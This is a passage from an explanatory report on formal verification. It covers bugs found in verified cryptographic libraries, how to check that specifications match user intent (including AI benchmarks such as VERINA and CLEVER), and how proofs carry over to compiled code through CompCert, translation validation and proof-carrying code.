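- Special instructions on some processors behave differently from the model in the proof.
- Code that calls verified functions leaves out a required check or mishandles an error.
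- A specification is consistent but omits a rule that real deployments need, such as the uniqueness of signatures that major cryptocurrencies require.
- Code that assembles verified parts into a complete function uses them in the wrong order or passes the wrong variable.
- The specification or the proof is itself wrong.

One of the bugs in unverified code caused decryption failures for users of the messaging app Signal, because two implementations of the same operation ordered bytes differently. Another was in the hpke-rs library, which derived its nonces from a 32-bit counter that silently returned to zero after 2³² (about 4.3 billion) messages. A *nonce* is a number that encryption schemes such as AES-GCM must never reuse with the same key. If a nonce repeats in AES-GCM, an attacker can recover the key that authenticates messages and use it to forge new ones.

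Kobeissi's company explains three of the four errors in specifications and proofs in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*. They concern ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM works with numbers from 0 to 3,328 and compresses them to a few bits each. To decompress a d-bit value y, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest integer. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the fraction:

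- correct: (3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ
- libcrux's specification: (3329·y + 1664) / 2ᵈ

The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down. It is correct for compression, which divides by 3,329, but the specification also uses it for decompression. For d = 1 and y = 0, the specification therefore gives 832 instead of 0.

The library's Rust code used the correct formula, so trying to prove that it matched the specification would have failed and exposed the error. But the build settings made F* accept this module without checking it. The second error, a missing step in the specification of encryption, went undetected for the same reason, and the running code was again correct. The third was a lemma stating that values between 0 and 4,095 fit into a single bit. The default settings skipped slow proofs, including this one, and Symbolic Software found no automated process in the repository that turned them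 on. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module as verified for correctness.

These three errors differ from Bentley's false model of arithmetic because the specification or lemma was wrong and no checker had compared it with anything. Running the skipped checks would have exposed all three. The fourth error would have been harder to expose that way because it was in an axiom, a statement that F* accepts without proof. The axiom described a multiplication instruction as multiplying a number by itself, so 3 times 5 would be 9.

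For comparison, Kobeissi examined the verified parts of Amazon Web Services' (AWS) cryptographic library. He found the same types of failure, but AWS managed them better. According to Red Sky Alliance, AWS discloses that its proofs cover only parts of the library, rechecks them whenever the code changes, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified for each processor.

Cryspen's co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied to Kobeissi's first findings on 12 February 2026, before the errors in specifications and proofs were public. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), he wrote that libcrux was a young, pre-release library, that its documentation stated which modules and properties had proofs, and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. He acknowledged two recent bugs, both in unverified code, and said he had introduced one of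 them. He also wrote that all the code must be reverified after every change to the repository. This is hard to reconcile with the skipped proofs that Symbolic Software later described.

The two sides still openly disagree, partly about conduct. Symbolic Software's *CE Labs’ Approach to TLS* (2026) accuses Cryspen of blocking its account, rejecting its fixes and then applying them without credit, and reports that Cryspen called its disclosures irresponsible. Cryspen's security advisory, GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), does name Kobeissi as the first to report two of the bugs. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* quotes Bhargavan as later telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

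The technical disagreement is largely about what counts as verified code. The three ML-KEM errors were not in code whose proof a checker had accepted, and the Rust code for the first two was correct anyway. But the errors were in code that the documentation lists as verified. A user choosing a library must rely on the documentation unless they read the build scripts, so Kobeissi's complaint seems fair even if only code with an accepted proof counts as verified.

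### A handshake that the proofs did not fully model

A protocol proof can fail to protect users even when the specification has no errors and the checker works correctly. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks. When a phone joins such a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on a fresh key. More than a decade earlier, researchers had proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity.

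When the phone receives the third message, it installs the key, meaning that it starts using the key to encrypt, and replies with the fourth message. If the fourth message doesn't arrive, the access point sends the third again. The phone then installs the same key again, which resets the counter it uses to make nonces. An attacker who blocks the fourth message can therefore make the phone reuse nonces.

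WPA2's usual encryption combines each packet with a stream of bits that depends only on the key and the nonce. If two packets p₁ and p₂ use the same stream k, the attacker sees c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k, where ⊕ adds bits without carrying. The stream cancels out:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂

An attacker who can guess the contents of p₁, perhaps because it is a standard request, can calculate p₂.

The attacker never learns the key and never impersonates either side to the other during the handshake, so both proved properties still hold. The proofs modelled how the two sides agree on a key, but not when they install it or what happens if they install it twice. Wi-Fi users needed their traffic to stay private, and that depended on key installation, which was outside the model.

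Symbolic Software reports a similar gap in Bertie, another Cryspen project, which implements TLS 1.3, a protocol for secure internet connections. Verification research on Bertie had focused on the cryptographic properties of its handshake. Bertie's client checks that a server holds the private key belonging to the certificate it presents, but doesn't check who issued the certificate or which website it names. An impostor could create a certificate for any site, and the client would set up an encrypted connection to the impostor.

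### What the bug counts leave open

A violated theorem must have a false premise, so part of the pattern in these studies follows from logic alone. The studies also show which premises failed. Several failures involved facts that an experienced programmer would know, such as that networks duplicate packets and counters wrap around.

It is harder to tell how many bugs the proofs prevented. Fonseca and colleagues also reviewed known bugs in unverified distributed systems and found many protocol mistakes, even in mature systems. They found none in the three verified prototypes, which is encouraging, but the known bugs in mature systems had accumulated over years of use, while a single team examined the prototypes for some months. The team also warns that it may have missed bugs, and that three systems and 16 bugs are a small basis for generalising.

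None of these studies measures how often verified systems fail. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would need a denominator, such as hours of operation, or a random sample of all verified systems. Instead, they chose these cases by hand, often because the systems were prominent, and a search that finds nothing is less likely to become a paper. Adding up the bug counts across studies would also be misleading, because very different bugs count equally. A crash that happens only when a replica falls half a million requests behind counts as one bug, and so does a byte-order mistake that stopped Signal users from reading messages.

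Software that has been in use for years offers somewhat better evidence. HACL*, an older verified cryptographic library that Bhargavan helped to write, has been used since 2017, including in Firefox and Linux. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified source and add about 1,800 lines of unverified C. Bhargavan reports that in nine years the developers twice found errors in the specifications, and that users more often found bugs in the unverified C, many of them on processors the developers had not tested. But he does not give the total number of bugs or a measure of use, so his account is not enough to compare HACL* with an unverified library of the same age.

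## How can a specification be checked against what people need?

Attempting a proof exposes a faulty specification, such as the one in libcrux, only when the code does not match the specification. If both contain the same mistake, which can easily happen when one AI system writes both, the proof succeeds.

No proof can show that a specification captures what people need, because a proof relates only formal statements and people's needs start out informal. Lahiri concludes in *Evaluating LLM-driven User Intent Formalization* (2024) that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches its user's intent. His later survey, *Intent Formalization* (2026), gives the example of a request to remove the duplicates from a list of integers. The list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could become 1, 2, 3, 4, or 1, 3, 4 if the user wants every repeated number gone. Each reading has a precise specification and a provably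 correct program, and only the user can decide which reading is right.

Lahiri calls the translation of informal wishes into checkable statements *intent formalization*. The statements can be single tests, assertions that run with the program, full logical specifications, or descriptions in a special-purpose language from which a tool generates the code. No proof can show that these statements match what people want, but people can collect evidence about whether they do.

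### Sorting and the empty list

Suppose someone needs a function that sorts a list of integers, and specifies that its output must be in ascending order:

for all positions i < j, out[i] ≤ out[j]

A function that always returns the empty list satisfies this specification, and a proof assistant would accept the proof, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order.

Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out the empty list, but not a list of zeros. Requiring the same elements is not enough either, because 3, 1, 1 could then become 1, 3. The missing clause has to count how often each value occurs:

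for every value v, count(v, out) = count(v, in)

With both clauses, every list of integers has exactly one acceptable output.

One way to discover that a clause is missing is to write wrong programs on purpose and see whether the specification rejects them. Such a program is called a *mutant*, and so is a deliberately altered output. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriScale*, list seven wrong sorting programs, which they use to select good test inputs. The same programs can test a specification. For the input 0, −1, −2, −3, −4, the three versions above give these verdicts:

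| What the wrong program returns | Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the empty list | (empty) | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| the first element only | 0 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| copies of the first element | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| all zeros | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| the numbers from zero upwards | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
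| the input unchanged | 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| the input reversed | −4, −3, −2, −1, 0 | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The last program passes because reversing this list happens to sort it. For the input 2, 1, 3, the program returns 3, 1, 2, which all three versions reject.

Mutants reveal only omissions that somebody thinks of. If the function sorts emails by date, the two clauses allow emails with the same date to come out in any order. A user who wants them to keep their previous order needs a third clause, but a tester who doesn't know about this preference won't treat a swapped pair as a mistake.

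### Soundness and completeness

Lahiri calls a specification *sound* if it accepts all correct behaviour and *complete* if it rejects all wrong behaviour. Let C be the set of correct input-output pairs and A the set of pairs that the specification accepts. Then

sound: C ⊆ A  complete: A ⊆ C

For a sorting program, the specification "in ascending order" is sound but incomplete. "In strictly ascending order" is unsound because it rejects 1, 1, 3, the correct result for 3, 1, 1. People tend to notice unsoundness because they can't prove that a correct program meets the specification. Incompleteness is more dangerous because the proof can succeed even when the program is wrong.

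Nobody has a full list of C, so people estimate both properties from examples. To test soundness, they check that the specification accepts known correct outputs. To test completeness, they alter those outputs and count how many of the altered versions, called mutants, the specification rejects. For the input [3, 1, 1], the correct output is [1, 1, 3], and four mutants are [], [1, 3], [1, 1, 4] and [1, 3, 1]. "In ascending order" accepts the correct output but rejects only the last mutant, so it scores 25% for completeness. Adding the counting clause raises this to 100%. A team can calculate both scores before anyone writes the code.

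Both scores depend on the examples. A specification that accepts ten correct outputs may reject an eleventh, and mutants are informative only if they resemble mistakes that people or AI models make. Still, these checks can find errors that experts miss. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which GPT-4 had written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. It required that every element of the result occur in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. Requiring that an element be in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists fixes this. In the same collection, the automated checks found three specifications that reviewers had mislabelled and two with copying errors.

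Preconditions can be wrong too. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate this with a function that should return the first position of a key in a sorted array, or −1 if the key is absent. They give four faulty specifications:

- The precondition demands a strictly increasing array, so it excludes the valid input 10, 20, 20, 20, 30.
- The precondition checks only the array's length, so it admits the unsorted array 3, 2, 3.
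- The postcondition doesn't allow −1, so it rejects the correct answer when the key is 24.
- The postcondition allows any matching position, so for the key 20 it accepts position 3, although the first match is at position 1.

An overly strict precondition weakens the guarantee. A program that crashes on repeated elements would pass verification under the first specification, because the theorem doesn't cover arrays that contain them.

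### How well do AI models write specifications?

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 189 programming problems in Lean. Each has a description in English, a reference program, a reference specification and a set of tests, typically five correct input-output pairs and twelve wrong ones. A model has to write the program, the specification or the proof. The benchmark's software scores a specification by first trying to prove that it agrees with the reference. If that attempt fails, as it usually does, the software uses the tests instead. (*VERINA* swaps Lahiri's meanings of "sound" and "complete".) In 2025 the best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the problems and correct specifications for 52.3%, but completed only 4.9% of the proofs.

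The proof task is now nearly solved. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the AI system Aristotle settled 183 of the 189 statements, proving 160 and disproving 23.

Progress on specifications is harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 68.8% for specifications with Verina's original tests, but 44.4% with about 83 times as many. Its score for code fell less, from 96.8% to 86.2%. To make the additional tests, one model wrote programs designed to exploit weaknesses in other models' specifications, and the researchers kept the wrong outputs that those specifications had accepted. The new tests are therefore unusually hard, but easy tests can miss weak specifications such as "the output is sorted".

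Other work suggests that some reported failures are not real. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) examined 469 specifications that had failed Verina's tests and found that in 357 cases the test software itself had reported an error. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) inspected its own system's specifications by hand and judged 169 of 188 correct or defensible. These studies used different systems and scoring methods, so Verina currently gives no single reliable figure for how well AI models write specifications.

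Agarwal and colleagues tested generated specifications without comparing them to reference specifications. They took 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, where competitors can "hack" each other's solutions by submitting inputs designed to break them. They compiled each generated specification into a program and ran it on the site's official tests and on these hacks. Specifications from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, and those from two other leading models did so on 51% and 58%.

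Writing the specification was often harder than writing the program. The researchers could test GPT-5.3-Codex's Python code on 187 of the problems for which it had written faulty specifications, and the code was correct on 153. The model also judged its own specifications unreliably, approving 49 of 191 that had failed a test. *VeriBench* (2026), another Lean benchmark, likewise found that stating the right theorem was at least as serious a bottleneck as proving it.

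### Asking the user

Only the user knows what the program is meant to do, so the most direct check is to ask them. Users find examples easier to judge than formulas. Lahiri and his colleagues built TiCoder, which uses a language model to write several candidate programs for the same request, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and has the user judge whether a proposed output is right.

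For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", TiCoder might show the user a test in which the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 give 2, 2. If the user rejects the test because the result should not repeat elements, TiCoder discards the candidate programs that repeat them. The approved tests remain as a small partial specification.

In a study with 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged AI-written code 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. The method also depends on the candidate programs behaving differently. If they all contain the same misreading, TiCoder has no difference to ask the user about. For large programs, generating enough variety takes a lot of computation.

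### Translating the specification back

Another approach is to translate the formal statement back into English and compare it with the original requirement. Midspiral's *New open tool*, a newsletter from February 2026, introduced claimcheck, a program that automates this for Dafny. One language model describes a proved statement in English without seeing the requirement, because a reader who knows what a formula should mean tends to see that meaning in it. A second model then compares the description with the requirement and confirms or disputes the match.

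The documentation of a related tool, Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck*, has an example that shows what to look for. A function `clamp` should move a number x into the range from lo to hi. Its formal postcondition is

lo ≤ result ≤ hi

A blind translation would be "the result lies between lo and hi", which doesn't mention x. A function that always returns lo satisfies this postcondition, just as the empty list satisfies "in ascending order". To express clamping fully, the specification also has to require that the result be x when x is in the range, lo when x is below it, and hi when x is above it.

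claimcheck's developers tested it on 36 pairs of requirements and formal statements, 8 of which they had deliberately made wrong. According to Socket's *claimcheck*, the two-model version gave the right verdict in 96.3% of cases over three runs. A single model that translated first and compared afterwards, all in one response, scored 86.1%. The coding agent Claude Code, which saw everything at once, scored 69.4%. A checker that approved every pair would have scored 28 out of 36, or 77.8%, so the last result is worse than it looks. The versions also differed in their models and output formats, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of working blind, and eight wrong statements are too few to estimate how often the tool would miss one.

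### Proving expected consequences

People often have firm expectations that nobody wrote into the specification, and we can try to prove that these follow from it. For example, a sorted list should be as long as the original, and its first element should be the smallest. If the specification implies these statements, that is some evidence that it is right, although a proof cannot establish this.

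The first one follows from the counting clause. A list's length is the sum of the counts of all its values, so equal counts give equal lengths:

length(out) = Σᵥ count(v, out) = Σᵥ count(v, in) = length(in)

A team can check a specification by trying to prove from it the properties that users expect. For example, if a sorting specification requires only that the output be "in ascending order", it does not follow that the output contains every element of the input. An attempt to prove this will fail, and the counterexample, an empty output for a non-empty input, shows what is missing. The team should also prove that at least one program can meet the specification, since any property can be proved from a contradictory one.

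The same approach can test whether a specification is too strict. Midspiral's *New Post*, about web applications, suggests describing which interpretations of a user's request are acceptable and proving that the system doesn't reject a valid action. Someone then has to check that description too.

Failed proofs about programs can also expose bad specifications. One of the Verina statements that Harmonic's Aristotle system disproved concerns a function that returns the k most frequent numbers in a list. *Aristotle Learns to Code* gives the counterexample 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 with k = 2. Both 4 and 1 occur twice, and the postcondition required tied numbers to appear in order of first occurrence. The reference program's answer did not follow that order. Harmonic blames the postcondition, but a disproof shows only that the program and the specification disagree, so a person has to decide which to change.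 At least two people reviewed every Verina problem, yet 23 of the 189 reference programs did not meet their specifications.

### Comparing with a reference specification

If an expert has already written a trustworthy specification, a proof can establish that a new one is equivalent to it. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 161 Lean problems based on this idea. A model reads an English description, writes a specification, and must prove it equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference specification. The reference specifications describe results without giving a method for computing them, so a model can't copy one as its program. In 2025 the best systems completed both parts for 1 of the 161 problems.

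By May 2026 the best result was 59 out of 161, obtained by Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. They traced much of the remaining difficulty to the benchmark. Their audit found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In another 13 cases, the English description allowed a sensible reading that differed from the reference.

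The most common single error, found in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". Suppose the intended rule is that if a list is not empty, the result is its largest element. With "and", the specification also requires the list to be non-empty. An empty list then makes it false whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it.

Such errors can also make a successful proof meaningless. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy them, so any two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent. This happened in two of the accepted equivalence proofs. Proving that each specification can be satisfied would rule this out.

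Sosso and colleagues also counted how often the agents succeeded if any defensible reading of the description was accepted. By this measure, Claude wrote a valid specification and a provably correct program for 151 of the 157 feasible problems (96.2%) over two attempts. This result is less certain than the figure of 59 because the agents judged which readings were defensible, although the researchers inspected Claude's work.

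Ambiguity was hard to remove. The researchers asked Claude to list all reasonable readings of 105 problems where its earlier specification had not matched the reference. It produced 290 specifications, of which 15 were provably equivalent to a reference. Proving programs correct also failed to expose about half of the faulty references, mostly because the agents could write programs that met them.

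### Systems with no specification to find

All these methods assume that the user has a definite intent, or could form one when asked. Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* that this is false for most systems. In its view, verifying a widely used compiler such as GCC would be extremely expensive but not mysterious, because people broadly agree on what a compiler should do. It argues that nobody could start verifying a web browser, because nobody can define precisely what a correct one is.

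Galois thinks formal specification suits systems with a clean mathematical description, a clear boundary, broad agreement about what they should do, and specifications that change little during development. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels fit this description and are also the best-known successes of verification. For other systems, clients tend to have either a two-slide presentation or thousands of pages of requirements that don't match the system. When Galois asks whether some unusual behaviour should be allowed, these clients often reply that they have never thought about it.

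PDF is hard to specify, even though it has a well-maintained standard and many implementations. Users who can't open a file usually blame the PDF reader, not the program that created the file. Readers therefore try to repair files that break the standard, and each does so differently. In a large collection that Galois studied, some files clearly followed the standard and some were clearly malicious, but most fell into neither group. Galois worked with the PDF Association for several years on a formal specification, as part of SafeDocs, a US defence research project. By Galois's own account, the result described neither what PDF readers do nor what they should do.

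This is good evidence about PDF, but not every format has the same problem. Lahiri reports that a system called 3DGen turned the English standards for 20 network formats into formal descriptions, from which another tool generated provably correct parsers. Galois also accepts that most systems have a core that follows some formal specification. Its argument is about a specification that covers everything. Galois predicts that once AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify the compilers and microkernels and then get stuck.

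### What partial specifications can exclude

A specification can be useful without defining a good PDF reader. For example, we can specify that no file, however malformed, makes the reader write outside its own memory, without agreeing on what a PDF is. This specification is as incomplete as "in ascending order", since a reader that displayed a blank page for every file would satisfy it, but it rules out a class of failures that attackers exploit. Galois itself gives the similar example of Rust's borrow checker, which ensures that programs written in the safe part of the language have no memory errors, whatever else they do.

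Even rough specifications catch real mistakes. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught about one in eight bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real faults from large Java projects. Adding more detail brings diminishing returns. Wayne, in *using formal methods*, estimates that going from 95% to 99% correct takes much more work than going from 85% to 95%, and he recommends that most people stop before that point.

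Which properties are proved matters more than how many. Pavel Panchekha describes a project at the University of Washington to verify the software of a neutron therapy machine for cancer patients. Nobody knows enough to prove that the machine cures cancer, but its designers know when the beam should be on or off, and it is possible to prove that the software follows that plan.

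## How is a proof about source code carried over to the compiled program?

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and an optimising compiler also reorders, merges and deletes operations. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, points out that a compiler bug is worse for proved software than for tested software. Testers run the compiled program, so they may notice the compiler's mistakes, but a proof about the source cannot reveal them. Some makers of safety-critical software therefore switch optimisations off or read the generated assembly by hand, which is slow and doesn't provide a proof. The alternatives are to prove the compiler correct, check each compilation, or attach a proof to the compiled code.

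### What CompCert's theorem states

Leroy took the first route with CompCert. His theorem is about a program's *behaviours*. A program can terminate, run forever, or *go wrong*, and each behaviour also includes the inputs and outputs along the way. A program goes wrong when it reaches an operation to which the language gives no meaning, such as a division by zero or an access outside an array. C programmers call this *undefined behaviour*. A source program S is *safe* if none of its possible behaviours goes wrong. For compiled code C, the theorem is

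if compile(S) = OK(C) and S is safe, then behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(S)

*Semantic preservation* is a case of refinement. The compiled program need not have every behaviour the source allows, because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression.

As with any refinement, a specification proved for all behaviours of the source program S also holds for the compiled program C, provided that the specification forbids going wrong. S must be safe for this to follow, and proving such a specification shows that it is.

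The safety condition allows the compiler to make more optimisations. For example, a compiler can speed up a program by deleting a division whose result is never used. But if the divisor is zero, the source program goes wrong and the optimised one doesn't, so a theorem without the condition would rule out this optimisation. With the condition, somebody has to prove the source free of undefined behaviour. If a proof covers a program's output but not its array accesses, a verified compiler guarantees little about the compiled program.

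The theorem has other limits. It allows the compiler to stop with an error message, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Leroy's model also assumes unlimited memory, so code compiled by CompCert could also exhaust its stack and crash, as Verdi's server did. The behaviours the theorem covers do not include running time.

### A simulation proof for one optimisation

To see how such a theorem is proved, take this program, in which `read` gets a whole number from the user:

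1. x := read()
2. t := 100 / x
3. y := x + 1
4. print(y)
5. stop

Nothing uses t, so the compiler replaces line 2 with an instruction that does nothing. To justify this, we choose a relation between the states of the two programs and show that it holds at the start and still holds after every step. Here, the relation holds if both programs are at the same line and all variables except t have the same values.

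- At the start, both programs are at line 1 with the same values, so they match.
- At line 1, both read the same number into x.
- At line 2, if x is not zero, the original sets t and moves on, and the optimised program just moves on. They may now differ in t, which the relation permits. If x is zero, the original has no next step, so there is nothing to match.
- At lines 3 and 4, neither program reads t, so both compute and print the same y.
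- At line 5, both stop.

By induction on the number of steps, whenever the original doesn't go wrong, the optimised program can take the same inputs and produce the same outputs. This is called a *forward simulation*. The theorem requires the opposite direction, that the compiled program does nothing the source doesn't allow. Leroy gets this from a separate proof that the assembly language is deterministic, meaning that a program has only one possible behaviour for given inputs. If the user enters 4, the original prints 5, so the optimised program can print 5, and determinism rules out any other behaviour.

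If the user enters 0, the original program has undefined behaviour and the optimised program prints 1. The proof permits this. Under the usual rule, described in *Combining Small-Step and Big-Step Semantics to Verify Loop Optimizations* (2026), a compiler may replace undefined behaviour with something else but must preserve all inputs and outputs up to that point.

A real compiler would delete line 2. The original program then takes a step while the compiled program takes none. If the proof allowed this without limit, it would accept a compiler that turned an endless silent loop into a program that stops. To prevent this, the proof gives each state a natural number, called a *measure*, that must fall whenever the compiled program takes no step. Since a natural number can't fall forever, the original program can't keep taking steps forever while the compiled program takes none. In the example,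 the measure can be 1 at line 2 and 0 everywhere else. According to *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (2022), each pass of CompCert has its own measure.

CompCert consists of many passes like this one, and each has its own proof. Since semantic preservation is transitive, the proofs combine into one theorem about the whole chain.

### CompCert4Lean

The first version of CompCert took about three person-years. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reports that one expert directing parallel AI agents ported the current version from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The agents had the finished Rocq proofs to work from, so the six weeks don't show how fast they could verify a new compiler. But 149,038 lines of Rocq became 391,963 lines of Lean, and only 3 of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction.

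The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, and left most of the 4,908 recorded proof obligations for later. The first audit then found that 1,091 statements had become `True`, so Lean would have accepted trivial proofs that established nothing. The project had still built without errors, partly because its main build file didn't import any of the translated modules. Reviewing and repairing the definitions took about 59% of the recorded AI usage, more than the proofs did.

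The finished theorem covers the path from a parsed and type-checked C program to a data structure representing x86-64 assembly. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Users still have to trust:

- the formal definitions of C and of x86-64 assembly,
- the preprocessor, parser, assembly printer, assembler and linker, which CompCert's proof doesn't cover either and some of which have had bugs,
- the Lean kernel, in place of Rocq's,
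- the Lean compiler and runtime, along with an ordinary C compiler, because Lean programs are first translated into C,
- new, unverified code that passes programs between the Lean part and the older parts.

The definitions deserve the most attention, because nobody has proved that the Lean versions mean the same as the Rocq ones. If the agents mistranslated a rule of C, the theorem could apply to a slightly different language. Wang and colleagues compared the two compilers on 18,807 programs and found identical intermediate code after each of nine stages. When they deliberately broke individual passes, this comparison caught every fault. This is strong evidence that the port compiles as CompCert does. They acknowledge, however, that the tests do not check the definitions of C and assembly, for which the audits are the evidence. In the last review of the proof inventory, 25 of the 166 units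 still lacked an accepted result, and the expert waived the remaining checks after a targeted repair.

The port is also a test of whether agents can extend a verified compiler. In 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra added three optimisation passes with proofs, and the compiled test programs ran in 11.7% less time than with the original CompCert. When the same model was given the Rocq version, the reduction was 2.3%. The model made one attempt with each version, so the difference may not be due to Lean.

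One of the new passes swaps neighbouring instructions that don't depend on each other. Halfway through a swapped pair, the source has executed one instruction and the compiled program has executed the other, so their states don't match in the simple sense used above. The agent's simulation relation keeps track of this partial progress until both programs have executed both instructions.

### Checking one compilation at a time

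CompCert uses a verified checker to examine the output of its register allocator, which decides what to keep in the processor's registers. The checker runs on every compilation, and compilation fails if the check does. This method, called *translation validation*, shows that each accepted output is correct for its input, without a proof that the allocator is always correct.

The developers of seL4 wanted their proof to hold for a kernel compiled with GCC, a large, unverified compiler. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein extended the proof from the C code to the binary. One tool translates each function in the binary into logic, using a formal model of the ARM processor. Another translates the corresponding C function into the same notation. A third searches for matching points in the two versions and for relations between their variables at those points. Automatic solvers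 then check that the relations hold at the start and still hold after each stretch of code between matching points.

A small loop shows what the solvers have to check. The C code sets n four-byte numbers in an array `a` to zero:

`for (i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;`

The compiler has removed the counter i. Its version keeps an address p, which starts at the beginning of the array, and an end address e = a + 4n. It writes a zero at p, adds 4 to p, and stops when p = e. The relation to find is

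p = a + 4i and i ≤ n

The relation p = a + 4i holds at the start, where i = 0 and p = a. In each pass, the C code writes to a[i], which is at address a + 4i, and the binary writes to the same address, p. Then i grows by 1 and p by 4, so the relation still holds. Both loops must also stop together. The C loop stops when i = n and the binary loop when 4i = 4n, and these conditions are equivalent unless the 32-bit addresses wrap around. If the array has n elements, it has to fit in memory, so the addresses can't wrap. If it has fewer, the C code has undefined behaviour, so the checker may ignore that case.

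This is again a simulation proof, but it covers only one source program and its compiled version. The seL4 check works on the kernel when an unmodified GCC 4.5.1 compiles it at the first optimisation level, and on most of the kernel at the second. Like the C proof, it does not cover the kernel's hand-written assembly.

Validation is attractive mainly because people can keep their compiler. On 29 test programs, Wang and colleagues found that code from GCC took about 20% less time to run than code from CompCert. The validator can also be much simpler than the compiler. Leroy shows that if the validator is proved correct, using it to check the output of an unverified compiler gives the same guarantee as a verified compiler.

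A verified compiler needs its proof only once, while a validator has to succeed on every build. No program can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so a validator has to reject some correct compilations. A new compiler version or an unfamiliar optimisation can cause many such rejections. Rose and Bansal (2024) note in *Modeling Dynamic (De)Allocations of Local Memory for Translation Validation* that earlier validators of this kind, including seL4's, could not handle local variables whose addresses the program uses. Their own validator can, but they tested it on C functions of around 100 lines or less, and it doesn't support optimisations across functions. It also assumes that the compiled program never runs out of stack space.

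Leroy found validation most useful for advanced optimisations, where the method is complicated but the result is fairly easy to check. For simple translation steps, he preferred to prove the compiler itself correct. The input and output of an optimisation pass are also often in the same language, so if a check fails, the compiler can keep the unoptimised version instead of stopping.

### Proof-carrying code

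Using a verified or validated compiler requires the source code, which a user who downloads a compiled program often doesn't have. In *proof-carrying code*, the producer sends a proof along with the program, and the receiver checks the proof before running the program. Like a proof made directly on a binary, this proof is about the compiled code, so the receiver doesn't have to trust the producer or the compiler.

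Suppose the receiver requires that a program write only to its own 100-element buffer. A loop in the program writes to position i, and the producer sends the loop invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ 100 with the program. The checker confirms that the invariant is true at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that the loop writes only when i < 100. The producer supplies the invariant because finding one can be hard, while checking one is usually quick. If someone alters the program before it arrives, either the check fails or the altered program still writes only to the buffer.

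Java has long used a simple version of proof-carrying code. Its compiled files contain type information, which a checker uses to confirm that the code handles its data consistently. Proof-carrying code normally guarantees one fixed property of this kind, which a compiler can prove automatically. It doesn't show that the program behaves as its source specifies. A producer could also prove a richer property of the source and have the compiler convert the proof into one about the compiled program. Leroy notes that a verified compiler could in theory do this, but a naive version would attach the correctness proof of the entire compiler to each program.

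### Translating production code into a prover's language

Most production code is in languages that proof assistants don't understand. One solution is to translate it into one that they do. Aeneas does this for Rust and Lean. A companion tool, Charon, takes the Rust compiler's own intermediate version of the program, and Aeneas turns it into Lean functions. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, give an example based on ML-KEM, which replaces a number x by its remainder after division by 3,329 without using a slow division:

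- quotient := (x · 1,290,168) / 2³², rounded down
- x := x − quotient · 3,329

The constant 1,290,168 is 2³² / 3,329, rounded up. For x = 5,000 the quotient is 1 and the result is 1,671, which is correct. The Rust function overwrites x in memory, but the Lean version has no memory, so it returns the new value. This is possible because Rust's rules prevent other parts of the program from using x while the function changes it. In the Lean version, each multiplication and subtraction can fail, because the result may not fit in Rust's 64-bit numbers. The theorem is that if x < 2 · 3,329, nothing fails and the result is x mod 3,329.

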